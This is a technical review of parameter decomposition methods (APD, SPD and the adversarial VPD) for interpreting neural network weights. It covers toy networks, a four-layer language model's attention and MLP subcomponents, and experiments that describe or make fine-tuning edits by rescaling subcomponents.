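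SPD found five subcomponents for W, as before, and two for the identity matrix. The two are active on almost every input, so we would group them into one rank-two component. Their individual directions don't matter as long as the two subcomponents add up to the identity. In the larger network, SPD found 40 subcomponents for W and 10 for the identity matrix. The length ratios for W were 0.992 and 1.031. APD failed to find the correct components in this kind of network.

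Using one subcomponent per feature doesn't work. Let f₁ to f₅ be the five feature directions in the plane. The matrices 0.4fᵢfᵢᵀ add up to the identity, so they are faithful. But if the input is f₁, the first matrix outputs only 0.4f₁. The other four together supply the remaining 0.6f₁, so we can't remove them, and this split needs more active subcomponents than the two that SPD found.

We could make each piece strong enough to work alone by using fᵢfᵢᵀ. These pieces add up to 2.5 times the identity, so we would also need filler equal to −1.5 times the identity. Without random masks, this would look like an improvement, because each feature would need one active piece instead of two. With random masks, the output for f₁ could be anything from −0.5f₁, when the masks keep the filler and remove the other four pieces, to 2.5f₁, when they remove the filler and keep the other four pieces. The correct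 output is f₁, so the reconstruction loss would be high.

By contrast, a transcoder is a sparse dictionary whose latents don't have to add up to the weights of the layer it replaces. It uses a few active latents to predict the layer's output from the layer's input. For the identity matrix, it could have one latent for each of the five features, with a threshold to block interference. It could then add a latent for each pair of features, so that an input with two features would need one active latent instead of two. A larger dictionary could keep lowering its loss by making finer distinctions, such as between strong and weak versions of each feature.

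Bushnaq and colleagues argue this but did not train a transcoder to compare. Their experiment shows that SPD stopped at the right number, which is the more important half of the claim.

Whether a linear map is a single component depends on which features appear together in the data, as well as on the matrix. Braun and colleagues argue that their losses would be lowest with one d-dimensional component for a d-dimensional linear map. But in the four-feature example, where the features are perpendicular and appear one at a time, four separate components are simpler than one of rank four.

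### More functions than neurons

Both groups also decomposed a network in which the components are not columns of a stored matrix. It has to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. The inputs enter a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along random directions, so they don't line up with the axes. The network uses several neurons for each function and reuses each neuron across several functions.

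In the matrix that feeds the neurons, both methods found one component for each of the 100 functions. Each component used nearly the same neurons, with nearly the same strengths, as the original network did for that function. A claim about "part of the network" would need to refer to these components here, and no list of neurons or weights could identify them.

Braun and colleagues tested APD's components by removing half of them at random. In most cases, the output barely changed if they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if the removed half included them. Some components also carried part of a second function, so removing them sometimes worsened the output on inputs where they should have been irrelevant.

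The number of active components, which must be set before APD runs, explains part of this. On average, one input was active at a time. APD spread some functions over several components when Braun and colleagues allowed 1.28 components per input, but more components contained two complete functions when they allowed exactly 1.

The two methods give different results for the matrix that carries the neurons' output back to the residual stream. APD split it into about 100 components, roughly one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together on every input, which amounts to one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's result is right and that APD's result came from a poorly chosen number of active components. Their explanation is plausible, because SPD also produced roughly one subcomponent per function when they set the importance penalty too high, and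 the masked network then reproduced the output badly.

They also say they were originally unsure what the correct answer was. The experiment therefore can't confirm that SPD recovers a known mechanism for this matrix, because they relied partly on SPD to judge what the mechanism is.

When the 50 neurons were divided between two layers, both methods still found components for individual functions, with parts in both layers. APD made more errors than with one layer, and more of its components combined two functions. SPD also worked with 102 functions and 51 neurons over three layers, where APD worked poorly, though SPD's results with several layers depended on the random starting point. In each case, Bushnaq and colleagues already knew which subcomponents belonged together, and they had no general procedure for grouping them in a network whose mechanisms are unknown.

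APD was most sensitive to its settings in a network that Braun and colleagues built by hand to compute four trigonometric functions with separate sets of neurons. Minor changes produced very different components. They describe the decomposition they show as "cherry-picked" from many runs, and even that one put some weights in the wrong component.

### From toy networks to small transformers

Christensen and Smith adapted SPD to transformers. In the original version, a subcomponent's predicted importance at a token depends only on the activation at that token. If a sentence contains the word "bank" twice, once for a river and once for a business, an early layer may have the same activation for both, so they get the same predicted importance even if only one occurrence affects the answer. Christensen and Smith put a small attention layer before the networks that predict importance, so that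 the prediction for a token can also depend on the tokens around it.

They first decomposed a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. In its task, a special token appears once at a random position in the sequence and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed it the first time. The known solution is a two-step circuit called an induction head. The first layer adds information about the previous token to each token's position. In the second layer, the final token attends to the token whose predecessor matches it, and the model outputs that token.

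SPD recovered this circuit. The query and key matrices of both layers and the first layer's value matrix each needed one subcomponent, and these were active mainly at the expected positions. The second layer's value matrix used 11 subcomponents, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith think this matrix needs a higher rank because it has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens.

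The masked model's final output was almost identical to the original's, but its attention pattern matched well only in the second layer, where the divergence from the original pattern was 0.002, compared with 0.385 in the first layer. Christensen and Smith trained the decomposition only on the prediction at the final token, so it did not have to reproduce attention that made no difference to that prediction.

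They then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million weights, using just two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". A version of the loophole reappears here because most of the model's weights do nothing useful on these two sentences. The decomposition can use those weights to build a shortcut, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that write "golf" directly. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith added losses that replace a random selection of layers and leave the others in their original form, so that a shortcut can't rely on any particular layer being replaced.

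The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents across the whole model. Two were active only on the basketball sentence, at the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on the golf sentence, at "Woods". All three were in the first layer's MLP. Christensen and Smith then edited the original model by zeroing the virtual weight that connects each subcomponent's read direction to its write direction. This sharply reduced the probability of the correct sport for that athlete and had little effect on unrelated facts. The association from sport to athlete survived, and the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

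The edits are good evidence that these directions matter for the two facts, but weak evidence that the subcomponents are GPT-2's own units. A subcomponent that is active for Bryant and not for Woods might respond to basketball players in general, to American surnames or to something else, and two sentences are too few to tell which. Minimality helps little with so few inputs, because it penalizes a piece that combines ten mechanisms no more than a piece with one, unless some input in the data requires them separately.

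## How well does parameter decomposition describe a trained language model?

SPD tests whether an input needs a part of the network by switching that part on and off at random. This worked for small artificial networks, but Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues report in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that it fails on language models. After training with random masks alone, they found masks that weakened only supposedly unnecessary subcomponents but made the model match its original predictions worse than random guessing would. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for the most damaging masks during training. It also adds a penalty that grows with how often the model needs a subcomponent.

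### Why it isn't enough to remove every unused part at once

SPD and VPD require the model's output on an input to stay the same when any combination of the components marked unnecessary is removed. Removing all of them at once is a weaker check, because two components can cancel. Suppose component A raises a token's logit by 3 on some input and component B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so the weaker check would pass with both marked unnecessary. But removing only one changes the logit by 3, so SPD and VPD have to mark both as important.

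Random masks can detect a single large pair like A and B because they typically shift the logit by about 1.2. If 100 smaller pairs replaced it, each with one component that raises the logit by 0.3 and one that lowers it by 0.3, random masks would still typically shift the logit by about 1.2, because most of the changes cancel. But a mask that keeps every raising component and removes every lowering one would shift it by 30.

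VPD finds such masks by gradient ascent. It uses SPD's mask formula, g + (1 − g) · r, but repeatedly adjusts the r values to increase the difference between the original output and the masked one, instead of drawing them at random. Subcomponents with g = 1 still keep a mask of 1, so the search can only alter the masks of subcomponents that are at least partly dispensable according to the decomposition. During training, VPD adjusts the r values three times per batch of text and carries them over to the next batch. It also keeps SPD's random masks, mainly because training can otherwise stall early on.

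Any part of a matrix that the subcomponents don't reproduce goes into a remainder, whose importance is fixed at zero. The search can also weaken or remove the remainder, which makes it hard to hide useful computation there.

A separate transformer predicts the importances from activations throughout the model, including those at later tokens. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model they decomposed. So the predictions of which parts the model uses on each token come from a larger network that nobody has interpreted, and the masks are the main check on whether they are right.

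### One piece with two jobs

A rank-one matrix is a simple object, but it can still combine unrelated computations. Suppose one mechanism responds to opening quotation marks, with read direction f₁, and another responds to dates, with read direction f₂. If both write along g, their sum is

g · f₁ᵀ + g · f₂ᵀ = g · (f₁ + f₂)ᵀ,

which also has rank one. A single subcomponent can therefore do both jobs.

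SPD's penalty on importance does not encourage separating the two mechanisms. If each mechanism is necessary on 100 tokens in a batch, and the two are never necessary on the same token, the total is 200 whether there is one subcomponent or two. VPD adds a penalty proportional to n · log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of tokens on which the subcomponent is necessary. This expression equals 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530, for one merged subcomponent and 2 × 100 × log₂(101), or about 1,332, for two separate ones, so separating the mechanisms lowers the penalty.

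Bushnaq and colleagues introduced this penalty after seeing subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated things, depending on whether the input pointed along the read direction or against it. The penalty hasn't eliminated the problem. One subcomponent in the final decomposition is active on female names and text about women, but also in other contexts that may be scientific. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they have no principled measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and use the rank limit and the new penalty only as substitutes.

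### Ten thousand pieces, about 200 at a time

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on part of the Pile, a large public text dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available to VPD, 9,972 were "alive", meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed about 205 (2.1%) of these alive subcomponents per token.

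An SVD of the same matrices would give up to 18,432 pieces, so VPD describes the model with fewer pieces even though it could have used more. The second layer's query matrix has 768 rows and columns but only 15 live subcomponents. If the matrix has full rank, most of its directions are in the remainder or in subcomponents that are needed for almost no text.

Researchers tested the decomposition by running the model with different subcomponents switched on and measuring its loss on new text. They also compared each loss with the original model's loss at different points in training. For example, a version that recovers 10% of the pretraining compute predicts text only as well as the original did a tenth of the way through training.

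| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0, at full strength | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5, at full strength | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The masked versions therefore recover only 8 to 27% of the compute. This measure makes the gap look large because a model's loss falls slowly late in training, but the gap isn't trivial in perplexity either, which rises from about 15 to about 19 when only the subcomponents with non-zero importance are kept. Random masks leave the unimportant subcomponents partly switched on and do better, which suggests that those subcomponents still contribute something useful.

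Part of the difference may arise because training rewards good predictions under random and adversarial masks but not under the stricter masks in the last three rows. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily get near-perfect scores on those rows by training for them, but that this wouldn't show that the decomposition captured more of the model's computation. They also note that an autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered 10% when it replaced activations at a single layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD covers a whole model. This comparison is weak because the models differ enormously in size and training.

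### Transcoders and the training objective

Transcoders are the closest alternative for MLPs, since they are also meant to describe a computation and not just its result. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, either with transcoders or with VPD's subcomponents, and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active latents or subcomponents. They tested ordinary transcoders, which each reproduce one layer, and cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can also contribute to later layers.

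The choice of what to count could have favoured one method. A cross-layer latent affects several layers, for example, while VPD needs subcomponents in two matrices for each MLP. The comparison therefore used three measures: active pieces per matrix, active pieces per MLP output, and total parameters in the active pieces. VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did on all three measures.

But VPD's training directly rewards matching the model's final predictions, while standard transcoders learn to reproduce the output of each MLP. When the methods had matching training objectives, VPD's lead disappeared. VPD still performed more consistently across objectives, while transcoders tended to do well on the one they were trained for and worse on others. This consistency is an advantage, but it doesn't show that VPD gives a shorter description of the same computation.

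They also tested whether each piece responds to a recognizable kind of text. They gave a language model several passages that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as standard transcoder latents, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. The subcomponents scored better than latents from transcoders trained on the model's final predictions.

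Tests of this kind give little evidence about whether the model uses the pieces. In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which autoencoders with some weights frozen at, or kept close to, their random starting values scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

### The number of pieces stays the same

VPD seems to avoid the splitting that makes feature counts depend on dictionary size. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents. Each run ended with about 6,500 to 7,000 alive subcomponents and similar sparsity and accuracy. In contrast, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of them. The subcomponent counts may be below 9,972 because Bushnaq and colleagues used a different test of whether a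 subcomponent is alive.

If specialized pieces replace a shared mechanism, the masks can switch on several of them at once and spoil the output. This is why extra capacity doesn't help VPD, and why SPD found only two subcomponents for the inserted identity matrix.

SPD previously produced extra pieces when its importance penalty was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues now attribute most of this splitting to a flaw that let some masks fall below zero, and it largely disappeared when they corrected the flaw. They report the same resistance to splitting in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

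However, a stable count doesn't show that every run finds the same subcomponents. Two runs could each find 7,000 subcomponents but divide the weights among them differently. To rule this out, we would have to match the read and write directions from one run with those from another. The count is also stable only under changes to the number of available subcomponents. Changing the penalties could still change what VPD treats as one subcomponent.

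### Functions that span attention heads

Researchers often describe a transformer's attention one head at a time. A "previous-token head", for example, mostly attends to the token just before the current one. VPD doesn't have to divide attention by head, because a model usually stores the query weights of all the heads in a layer as a single matrix, and the key weights as another.

Each head compares a query from the current token with keys from the current and earlier tokens, and gives more attention to tokens with higher scores. Take a query subcomponent with read direction v and write direction u, and a key subcomponent with directions v′ and u′. If the activations at the two tokens are x and y, the pair adds

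(vᵀx) · (u_hᵀu′_h) · (v′ᵀy)

to the score in head h, where u_h and u′_h are the parts of the write directions that belong to that head. (This leaves out a rotation that makes the score depend on the distance between the tokens.) If vᵀx is 2, v′ᵀy is 3, and the middle product is 0.5 in one head and 0.2 in another, the same pair adds 3 to the first head's score and 1.2 to the second's.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that every query and key subcomponent in the model's second layer, which has six heads, had weight in more than one head. They rightly call this weak evidence, since even a random rank-one matrix would have weight in every head. We also need to know what the subcomponents do in each head.

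The clearest case is attention to the previous token. One head in this layer puts about 60% of its attention on that token, which fits the usual description of a previous-token head. But the behaviour seems to depend on a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that also have substantial weight in other heads. The query subcomponent is necessary on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%, and the two interact most strongly over short distances.

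When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had strongly attended to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect on this attention. The first subcomponent is also the largest in the matrix, so its size could explain part of the difference, but the experiment is still good evidence that one function can span several heads.

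The same query subcomponent also interacts with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common connecting words. Together they direct attention to recent boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. So the label "previous-token head" omits this second function of the head, as well as the other heads that attend to the previous token.

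Some functions are concentrated in fewer heads. Another query subcomponent, which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", has most of its weight in one head, a smaller share in a second and almost none elsewhere. It interacts with key subcomponents for "it", "there" and "here", which lets the model detect phrases such as "there is". In "she is", the query subcomponent still responds to the verb, but there is usually no matching key, so it has little effect on the output.

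A function can be spread across attention heads even though the architecture separates them, so a claim that a particular head holds a function needs its own evidence. The same applies to an MLP or a block of weights. In the examples that Bushnaq and colleagues traced from input to output, the computation passed through both attention and MLP matrices in several layers.

### Six subcomponents or 150

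Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next token. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that could produce this prediction. When they tested sets only with all other subcomponents switched off, they found six that together gave "her" a probability of 0.895. Four of these carry information about "princess" forward through attention, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun such as "her".

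The six subcomponents alone predict "her" better than the full model does, but they don't fully explain the prediction. When the researchers searched for the masks on the remaining subcomponents that most hurt this prediction, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, because the six can't suppress the other parts of the model that favour different words.

Requiring the set to withstand adversarial masks increased it to 150 subcomponents. The worst masks the search found still lowered the probability to 0.443. A similar sentence about a prince needed 160 subcomponents, and 95 of the first sentence's 150 were also among them at the same positions.

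A second example shows that the simple test can miss subcomponents the full model depends on. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing five attention output subcomponents from the second layer at the last token lowers this to 0.015. But when Bushnaq and colleagues switched off everything outside the set they had selected for this prediction, removing the same five left the probability at almost exactly 1.

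They argue that the same problem probably affects much of the research that identifies subnetworks by masking out the rest of a model. The two examples support this concern but don't show how common the problem is. The examples do show that a few parts can be enough to produce a behaviour even when the model itself uses many more to produce it.

### How much robustness is enough?

VPD's own decomposition fails when a search runs for enough steps. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the masked model's predictions diverged from the original's as they increased the number of search steps. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

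| Steps in the search | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of roughly 8. By 160 steps, the masked model's divergence is much higher than that, because the model assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. All of this divergence comes from weakening parts that the decomposition marks as wholly or partly unnecessary.

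Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they expect better search methods to improve it. But they also argue that complete robustness is the wrong target for a network with features in superposition. For example, a network might have 1,000 unused circuits that interfere slightly with a logit, half adding 0.01 each and half subtracting 0.01. These contributions sum to zero, and random masks would typically move the logit by only about 0.09. But a perfect adversary could raise it by 5 by removing only the negative contributions. To withstand this, the decomposition would have to mark hundreds of circuits as important even though the network isn't using them.

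For this reason, they limit how closely the search can tailor its masks to one passage. They suggest judging a decomposition by the removals someone might want to make. For example, a person who removes the subcomponents for biology is unlikely to accidentally choose the one combination that exploits the interference on an unrelated sentence.

The argument against perfect robustness is convincing, but it doesn't fully explain the results in the table. The search behind those figures had to use the same r values for all 128 passages in a batch, so it can't have succeeded by exploiting the interference on a single passage. Some of the damage probably comes from real errors in the decomposition.

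Another possible cause is that VPD tests rank-one subcomponents separately, even when several belong to one mechanism. If two subcomponents form one rank-two component, the adversary can remove just one of them, which nobody would want to do in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters.

They also have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough. This matters because they hope to combine explanations of single predictions into an account of the whole model. If one set of subcomponents explains the prediction of a pronoun and another explains the prediction of a closing bracket, using both sets together should still give the right prediction in each case. This fails if the bracket subcomponents interfere with the pronoun prediction when switched on.

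### Doubts about the approach

*Paper Summary*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, which led the work, lists four conditions for the subcomponents: they add up to the original network, are simple, are needed as rarely as possible, and still behave like the original model. According to the summary, if the subcomponents meet these conditions, "we can be confident that we've found real, computational structure". The remainder guarantees the first condition, but the masked versions meet the last one only approximately. Meeting all four would be good evidence of real structure, but it wouldn't prove that the network has only one such decomposition.

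Shi and colleagues describe parameter decomposition as "unaudited by third parties" and point out that nobody has tested whether it can separate real connections from interference in a network where both are known. If a matrix connects feature f to feature g, any feature that overlaps with f also connects to g, and a good decomposition should attribute both connections to a single piece that reads along f. We can't tell whether VPD does this in a language model, because we don't know which connections are real.

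The survey also reports that Olah and colleagues question parameter linearity, the assumption that a network's mechanisms add together in its weights. If some mechanisms don't add together this way, the pieces of a decomposition could still sum exactly to the network's weights without matching its mechanisms.

VPD also relies on differences in when the model needs each piece. It can find mechanisms that are almost always active, as the previous-token example shows. But if two mechanisms in the same matrix are both necessary on every token, their importance is always 1, and the masks never weaken either. Any other pair of rank-one matrices with the same sum would then work equally well, so VPD would not favor the correct pair. It could therefore have trouble separating mechanisms that affect nearly all of a model's text, such as those that set its general tone.

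It is also unclear how well the results will carry over to larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues examined only a few behaviours of a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, a size they chose for a first test rather than for practical use. Shi and colleagues note that the Gemma 2 models, for which researchers have published large collections of feature dictionaries, are one to three orders of magnitude larger.

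## Can a fine-tuning update be read or made in terms of parameter components?

A subcomponent u·vᵀ reads along v and writes along u, so we can edit a network by changing what one subcomponent writes or how strongly it writes. We could also describe an existing fine-tuning update as a list of such edits, but this is harder.

### Rewriting a subcomponent by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues wanted their four-layer model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Most colons have nothing to do with emoticons, so they couldn't just link the colon to the letter "o". But six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon, and weakly or not at all to the same character elsewhere.

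They chose one of the six, kept its read direction v, and replaced its write direction with −α·o, where o is the unit vector that raises the logit of "o" and α sets the strength. The minus sign is needed because vᵀx is negative when this subcomponent responds to an emoticon. If vᵀx is −2 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent adds 6o to the residual stream, and if vᵀx is close to zero, it adds almost nothing.

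For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to predict "o" at these positions and to keep the predictions for the 20 tokens on either side unchanged. Adapters trained on 947 examples beat the hand edit, with fewer side effects both near the emoticons and across the whole dataset. Adapters trained on only 10 examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more across the dataset.

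Bushnaq and colleagues used the subcomponent's activity to find training examples for the adapters, so the adapters also benefited from the decomposition. They measured success only on tokens where the subcomponent was active, so any emoticon it missed would not count against the hand edit. They call the example "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

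### Fine-tuning a single number

In August 2026, a researcher at Goodfire tried a more restricted edit on the same model. It keeps both directions of a subcomponent and trains only its scale, m:

W(m) = W + (m − 1) · u · vᵀ.

Setting m to 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, setting it to 0 removes the subcomponent, and setting it to −1 flips the sign of the subcomponent's output. Training can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse something the model already does, but it can't add anything new.

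The goal was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. Training pushed the loss on German text up to a ceiling of about 10.83 nats, the loss from giving every token the same probability. It also penalized any change in the model's predictions on English text. The researcher varied the amount of German text from 2 to 2,048 tokens, with no limit on English, and repeated each setting nine times with different German passages.

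The first version trained the scales of 16 subcomponents that a ranking had linked to German. With little German text, it damaged English less than rank-one LoRA adapters on all 24 decomposed matrices did. With more German text, the adapters caught up and then did better. Both methods also often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian. The researcher had meant to protect everything except German but mistakenly asked only for English to be preserved.

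A language model had labeled each subcomponent after seeing text that activates it. Thirteen of the 16 labels described foreign or non-English text in general, and one mentioned German alongside Swedish and Finnish. Only one mentioned German alone, so the researcher dropped the other 15 subcomponents and trained only the scale of that one, which is in the value matrix of the last layer (layer 3, counting from zero).

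The third column below gives the number of German tokens each method needed to push the German loss to the ceiling while raising the English loss by less than about 0.1 nats.

| Trained part | Trained numbers | German tokens needed | French and Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale | 1 | 4 | Almost unchanged |
| Rank-one adapter on the same value matrix | 1,536 | More than 4, fewer than 32 | Large damage |
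| Rank-one adapters on all 24 matrices | about 55,000 | 32 | Large damage |
| Rank-four adapters on all 24 matrices | about 221,000 | 32 | Less damage than with rank one, but still substantial |

The figures for the single scale come from runs that made m negative. Other runs made m very large, which also destroyed the model's German but did more damage to its English. We would expect this if the read direction responds slightly to English text. For example, if vᵀx is 1 on German text and 0.01 on English text, changing m from 1 to −2 changes what the subcomponent writes on English text by only 0.03, while changing m from 1 to 51 changes it by 0.5.

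The single scale damaged the model's Italian. The text that activates the subcomponent suggested that it doesn't respond only to German, so its label was incomplete. Neither the 16 scales nor the rank-one adapters damaged the model's performance on computer code, even though the training text contained no code. The researcher could only guess why the adapters didn't.

Changing this one number alters essentially all 589,824 entries of the 768-by-768 value matrix, so the coordinate sparsity of the update to that matrix is about zero. Coordinate sparsity over the whole model is above 99%, but only because the researcher changed no other matrix. We could not tell from either figure that the update rescaled one subcomponent.

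### Why the right matrix wasn't enough

The adapter on the same value matrix is the most informative control because it shows that putting the update in the right matrix did not make it selective. This adapter needed less German text than the adapters on all the matrices, but it still did a lot of damage to French, Spanish and Italian, and less to English text from outside the training set.

A rank-one adapter adds b·aᵀ to the matrix, and the single-number edit has the same form, with a = v and b = (m − 1)u. The adapter could therefore have learned this selective edit, but it didn't, probably because nothing in the training objective favored it.

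To see how this can happen, suppose German text activates two perpendicular features, "not English" and "German", each with a value of 1, while French text activates only the first. A gradient step on a German token adds an update that reads along that token's activation vector, the sum of the two feature directions. An adapter that reads along this sum responds with a strength of 2 to German, 1 to French and 0 to English. Reading along "German" alone would give 1, 0 and 0. Training on only German and English text doesn't penalize the response to French, so it doesn't favor the second option. This would explain the damage, but the study doesn't report which direction the adapter read along.

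The single scale avoided the problem because its read direction was already fixed. VPD had learned that direction from a large dataset that included other languages. The adapters did not start with such a direction, but they might also have spared French and Spanish if the researcher had included those languages in the text to preserve. The main caveat about the four German tokens is that this total leaves out all the German text used for the decomposition and the labels.

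This was an exploratory hackathon study of one very small model that doesn't write coherently even before editing. The researcher chose the single subcomponent after seeing that the first version damaged other languages, and didn't compare the method with a sparse autoencoder. A fair comparison would be hard to design because an autoencoder's directions lie in activation space. We could use one of those directions as the read direction of a rank-one adapter, but we would still have to find a write direction.

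### Component edits in larger models

Results from larger models are less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They picked target features from a separately trained autoencoder and removed the components that seemed to affect those features most. They then divided the change in the target features by the change in all the other features, and compared this ratio with the ratio from removing the same number of random components.

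When edits targeted a single feature using VPD's components, they were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 times as selective as random edits in the three models. Cao and colleagues' method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains a feature dictionary and a set of weight components together, and switches each component on only when its matching feature is active. Edits using ASPD's components were 3.1, 2.7 and 6.7 times as selective as random ones. Even so, the target features never changed more than about 5% as much as the other features.

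The VPD runs on the two larger models may have failed. On an odd-one-out test like the one described earlier, their components did no better than chance for Gemma-2-2B and barely better for Qwen-3-8B. A poor decomposition can't show whether a good one would allow selective edits, but there is still no result similar to the German one in a larger model.

### How much of an update can rescaling describe?

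Now suppose that someone has fine-tuned the four-layer model in the ordinary way, and we want to describe the update as a list of rescaled subcomponents:

ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each layer has four attention matrices with 768 × 768 entries and two MLP matrices with 768 × 3,072, for a total of 7,077,888 weights. The four layers together have 28,311,552 weights, so an update to these matrices has that many independent directions. Rescaling VPD's 38,912 subcomponents can produce at most 38,912 of them, or about 0.14%. If we rescale only the 9,972 live subcomponents, the limit is about 0.035%.

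An update in a random direction would have, on average, 0.14% of its squared length in this space, so most possible updates lie mostly outside it. Real updates aren't random, and the German edit lies entirely inside the space, but nobody has measured how much of an ordinary fine-tuning update does.

The same limit applies to other decompositions. *CERSA* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method called SVFit, which trains only the largest singular values of each matrix and freezes the singular vectors. A 768 × 768 matrix has 768 singular values, so even training all of them would cover only 0.13% of the independent directions in which the matrix can change.

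Subcomponents can also overlap, which makes it easy to misread even the part of an update that rescaling them can produce. Suppose two subcomponents have length one and an inner product of 0.5, and fine-tuning adds exactly one copy of the first. The update's inner products with the two subcomponents are 1 and 0.5, which suggests that both changed. Fitting both scales together gives the correct changes, 1 and 0.

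This kind of description can miss a new mechanism. Suppose a matrix doubles the four features u₁ to u₄, with one component 2uᵢuᵢᵀ for each feature, and fine-tuning adds 0.4u₃u₂ᵀ to connect u₂ to u₃. This update is perpendicular to all four components, so the best fit sets every scale change to zero. Anyone who looked only at the scales would conclude that fine-tuning had done nothing. We therefore need to report both the scale changes and how much of the update they leave unexplained.

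Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying this kind of analysis to the gradient at each training step. Part of a step would strengthen, weaken or modify existing subcomponents, and any part outside their span would count as new. A step-by-step record of this split could show when a run shifts from adjusting old mechanisms to building new ones, but the researchers haven't published one.

### Connecting old directions in new ways

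We can describe many more updates if we allow the read direction of one subcomponent to pair with the write direction of another:

ΔW = Σ S_cd · u_c · v_dᵀ,

where S_cd is the strength of the new connection from what subcomponent d reads to what subcomponent c writes. The connection from u₂ to u₃ now appears as a single non-zero coefficient.

How much this covers depends on the number of subcomponents. The second layer's query matrix has 15 live subcomponents. These make 225 pairs, which cover at most 0.04% of the possible directions. If a matrix of the same size had 1,000 subcomponents whose directions spanned the whole space, the million pairs could describe any update. But an update has only 589,824 entries, so there would be at least 410,176 independent ways to change the coefficients without changing the update.

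The same ambiguity arises when we split a matrix into one channel per feature. In the pentagon, strengthening the connections from the features at 72° and 288° to some output g by ε gives the same matrix as strengthening the connection from the feature at 0° by 0.618ε. If we chose the description with the fewest coefficients, we would report one changed connection, but we couldn't determine from the matrix whether we should report two instead. We might prefer one description if we knew which features were active in the training text, but the update doesn't contain that information.

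Singular vectors avoid this ambiguity because they are perpendicular. SVFT, another method that *CERSA* covers, freezes the singular values and trains a sparse adapter built from pairs of singular vectors. Its coefficients are unique once the singular vectors are fixed, though these have the limits described earlier.

Ambiguity matters less when we are making an update, because we choose the pairs ourselves. Bushnaq and colleagues propose training adapters whose read or write vectors must come from particular subcomponents. The Goodfire researcher suggests choosing which subcomponents to connect and letting gradient descent set the strengths. Either approach would let a model learn something new within limits we set in advance. Neither proposal has published results, and neither would help if the new behaviour needed a direction that none of the chosen subcomponents reads or writes.

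### Decomposing the update itself

Another option is to leave the original weights whole and split only the update into pieces, W₁ = W₀ + D₁ + D₂ + …. A method like VPD would look for pieces such that as few as possible are needed on each input to reproduce the fine-tuned model's output. On text where fine-tuning didn't change the output, the original weights alone would be enough.

A new mechanism would get its own piece, even if the original model never used its directions. The new connection from u₂ to u₃ would be the piece 0.4u₃u₂ᵀ. The German edit would also be a single piece, a negative multiple of u·vᵀ, but we would have to compare it with a decomposition of the original model to know that it reverses an existing subcomponent.

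Replacing an old mechanism is less straightforward. Suppose fine-tuning removes a component P and adds a component R that does the same job differently. The update is R − P, which we can split into R and −P. Applying only R gives the model both mechanisms, and applying only −P leaves it with neither. Both pieces would then count as necessary on the same inputs, and we would have to group them to see that one mechanism had replaced another.

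Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to an update, but as of October 2026 no published study appears to have done so. Researchers have split updates in simpler ways. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* applies singular value decomposition to the difference in weights between a base model and a LoRA fine-tune. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) separates the directions shared by several updates to the same model from those that belong to only one. This split depends on which updates are compared, so adding another task could change how an update is divided even if the update itself stays the same.

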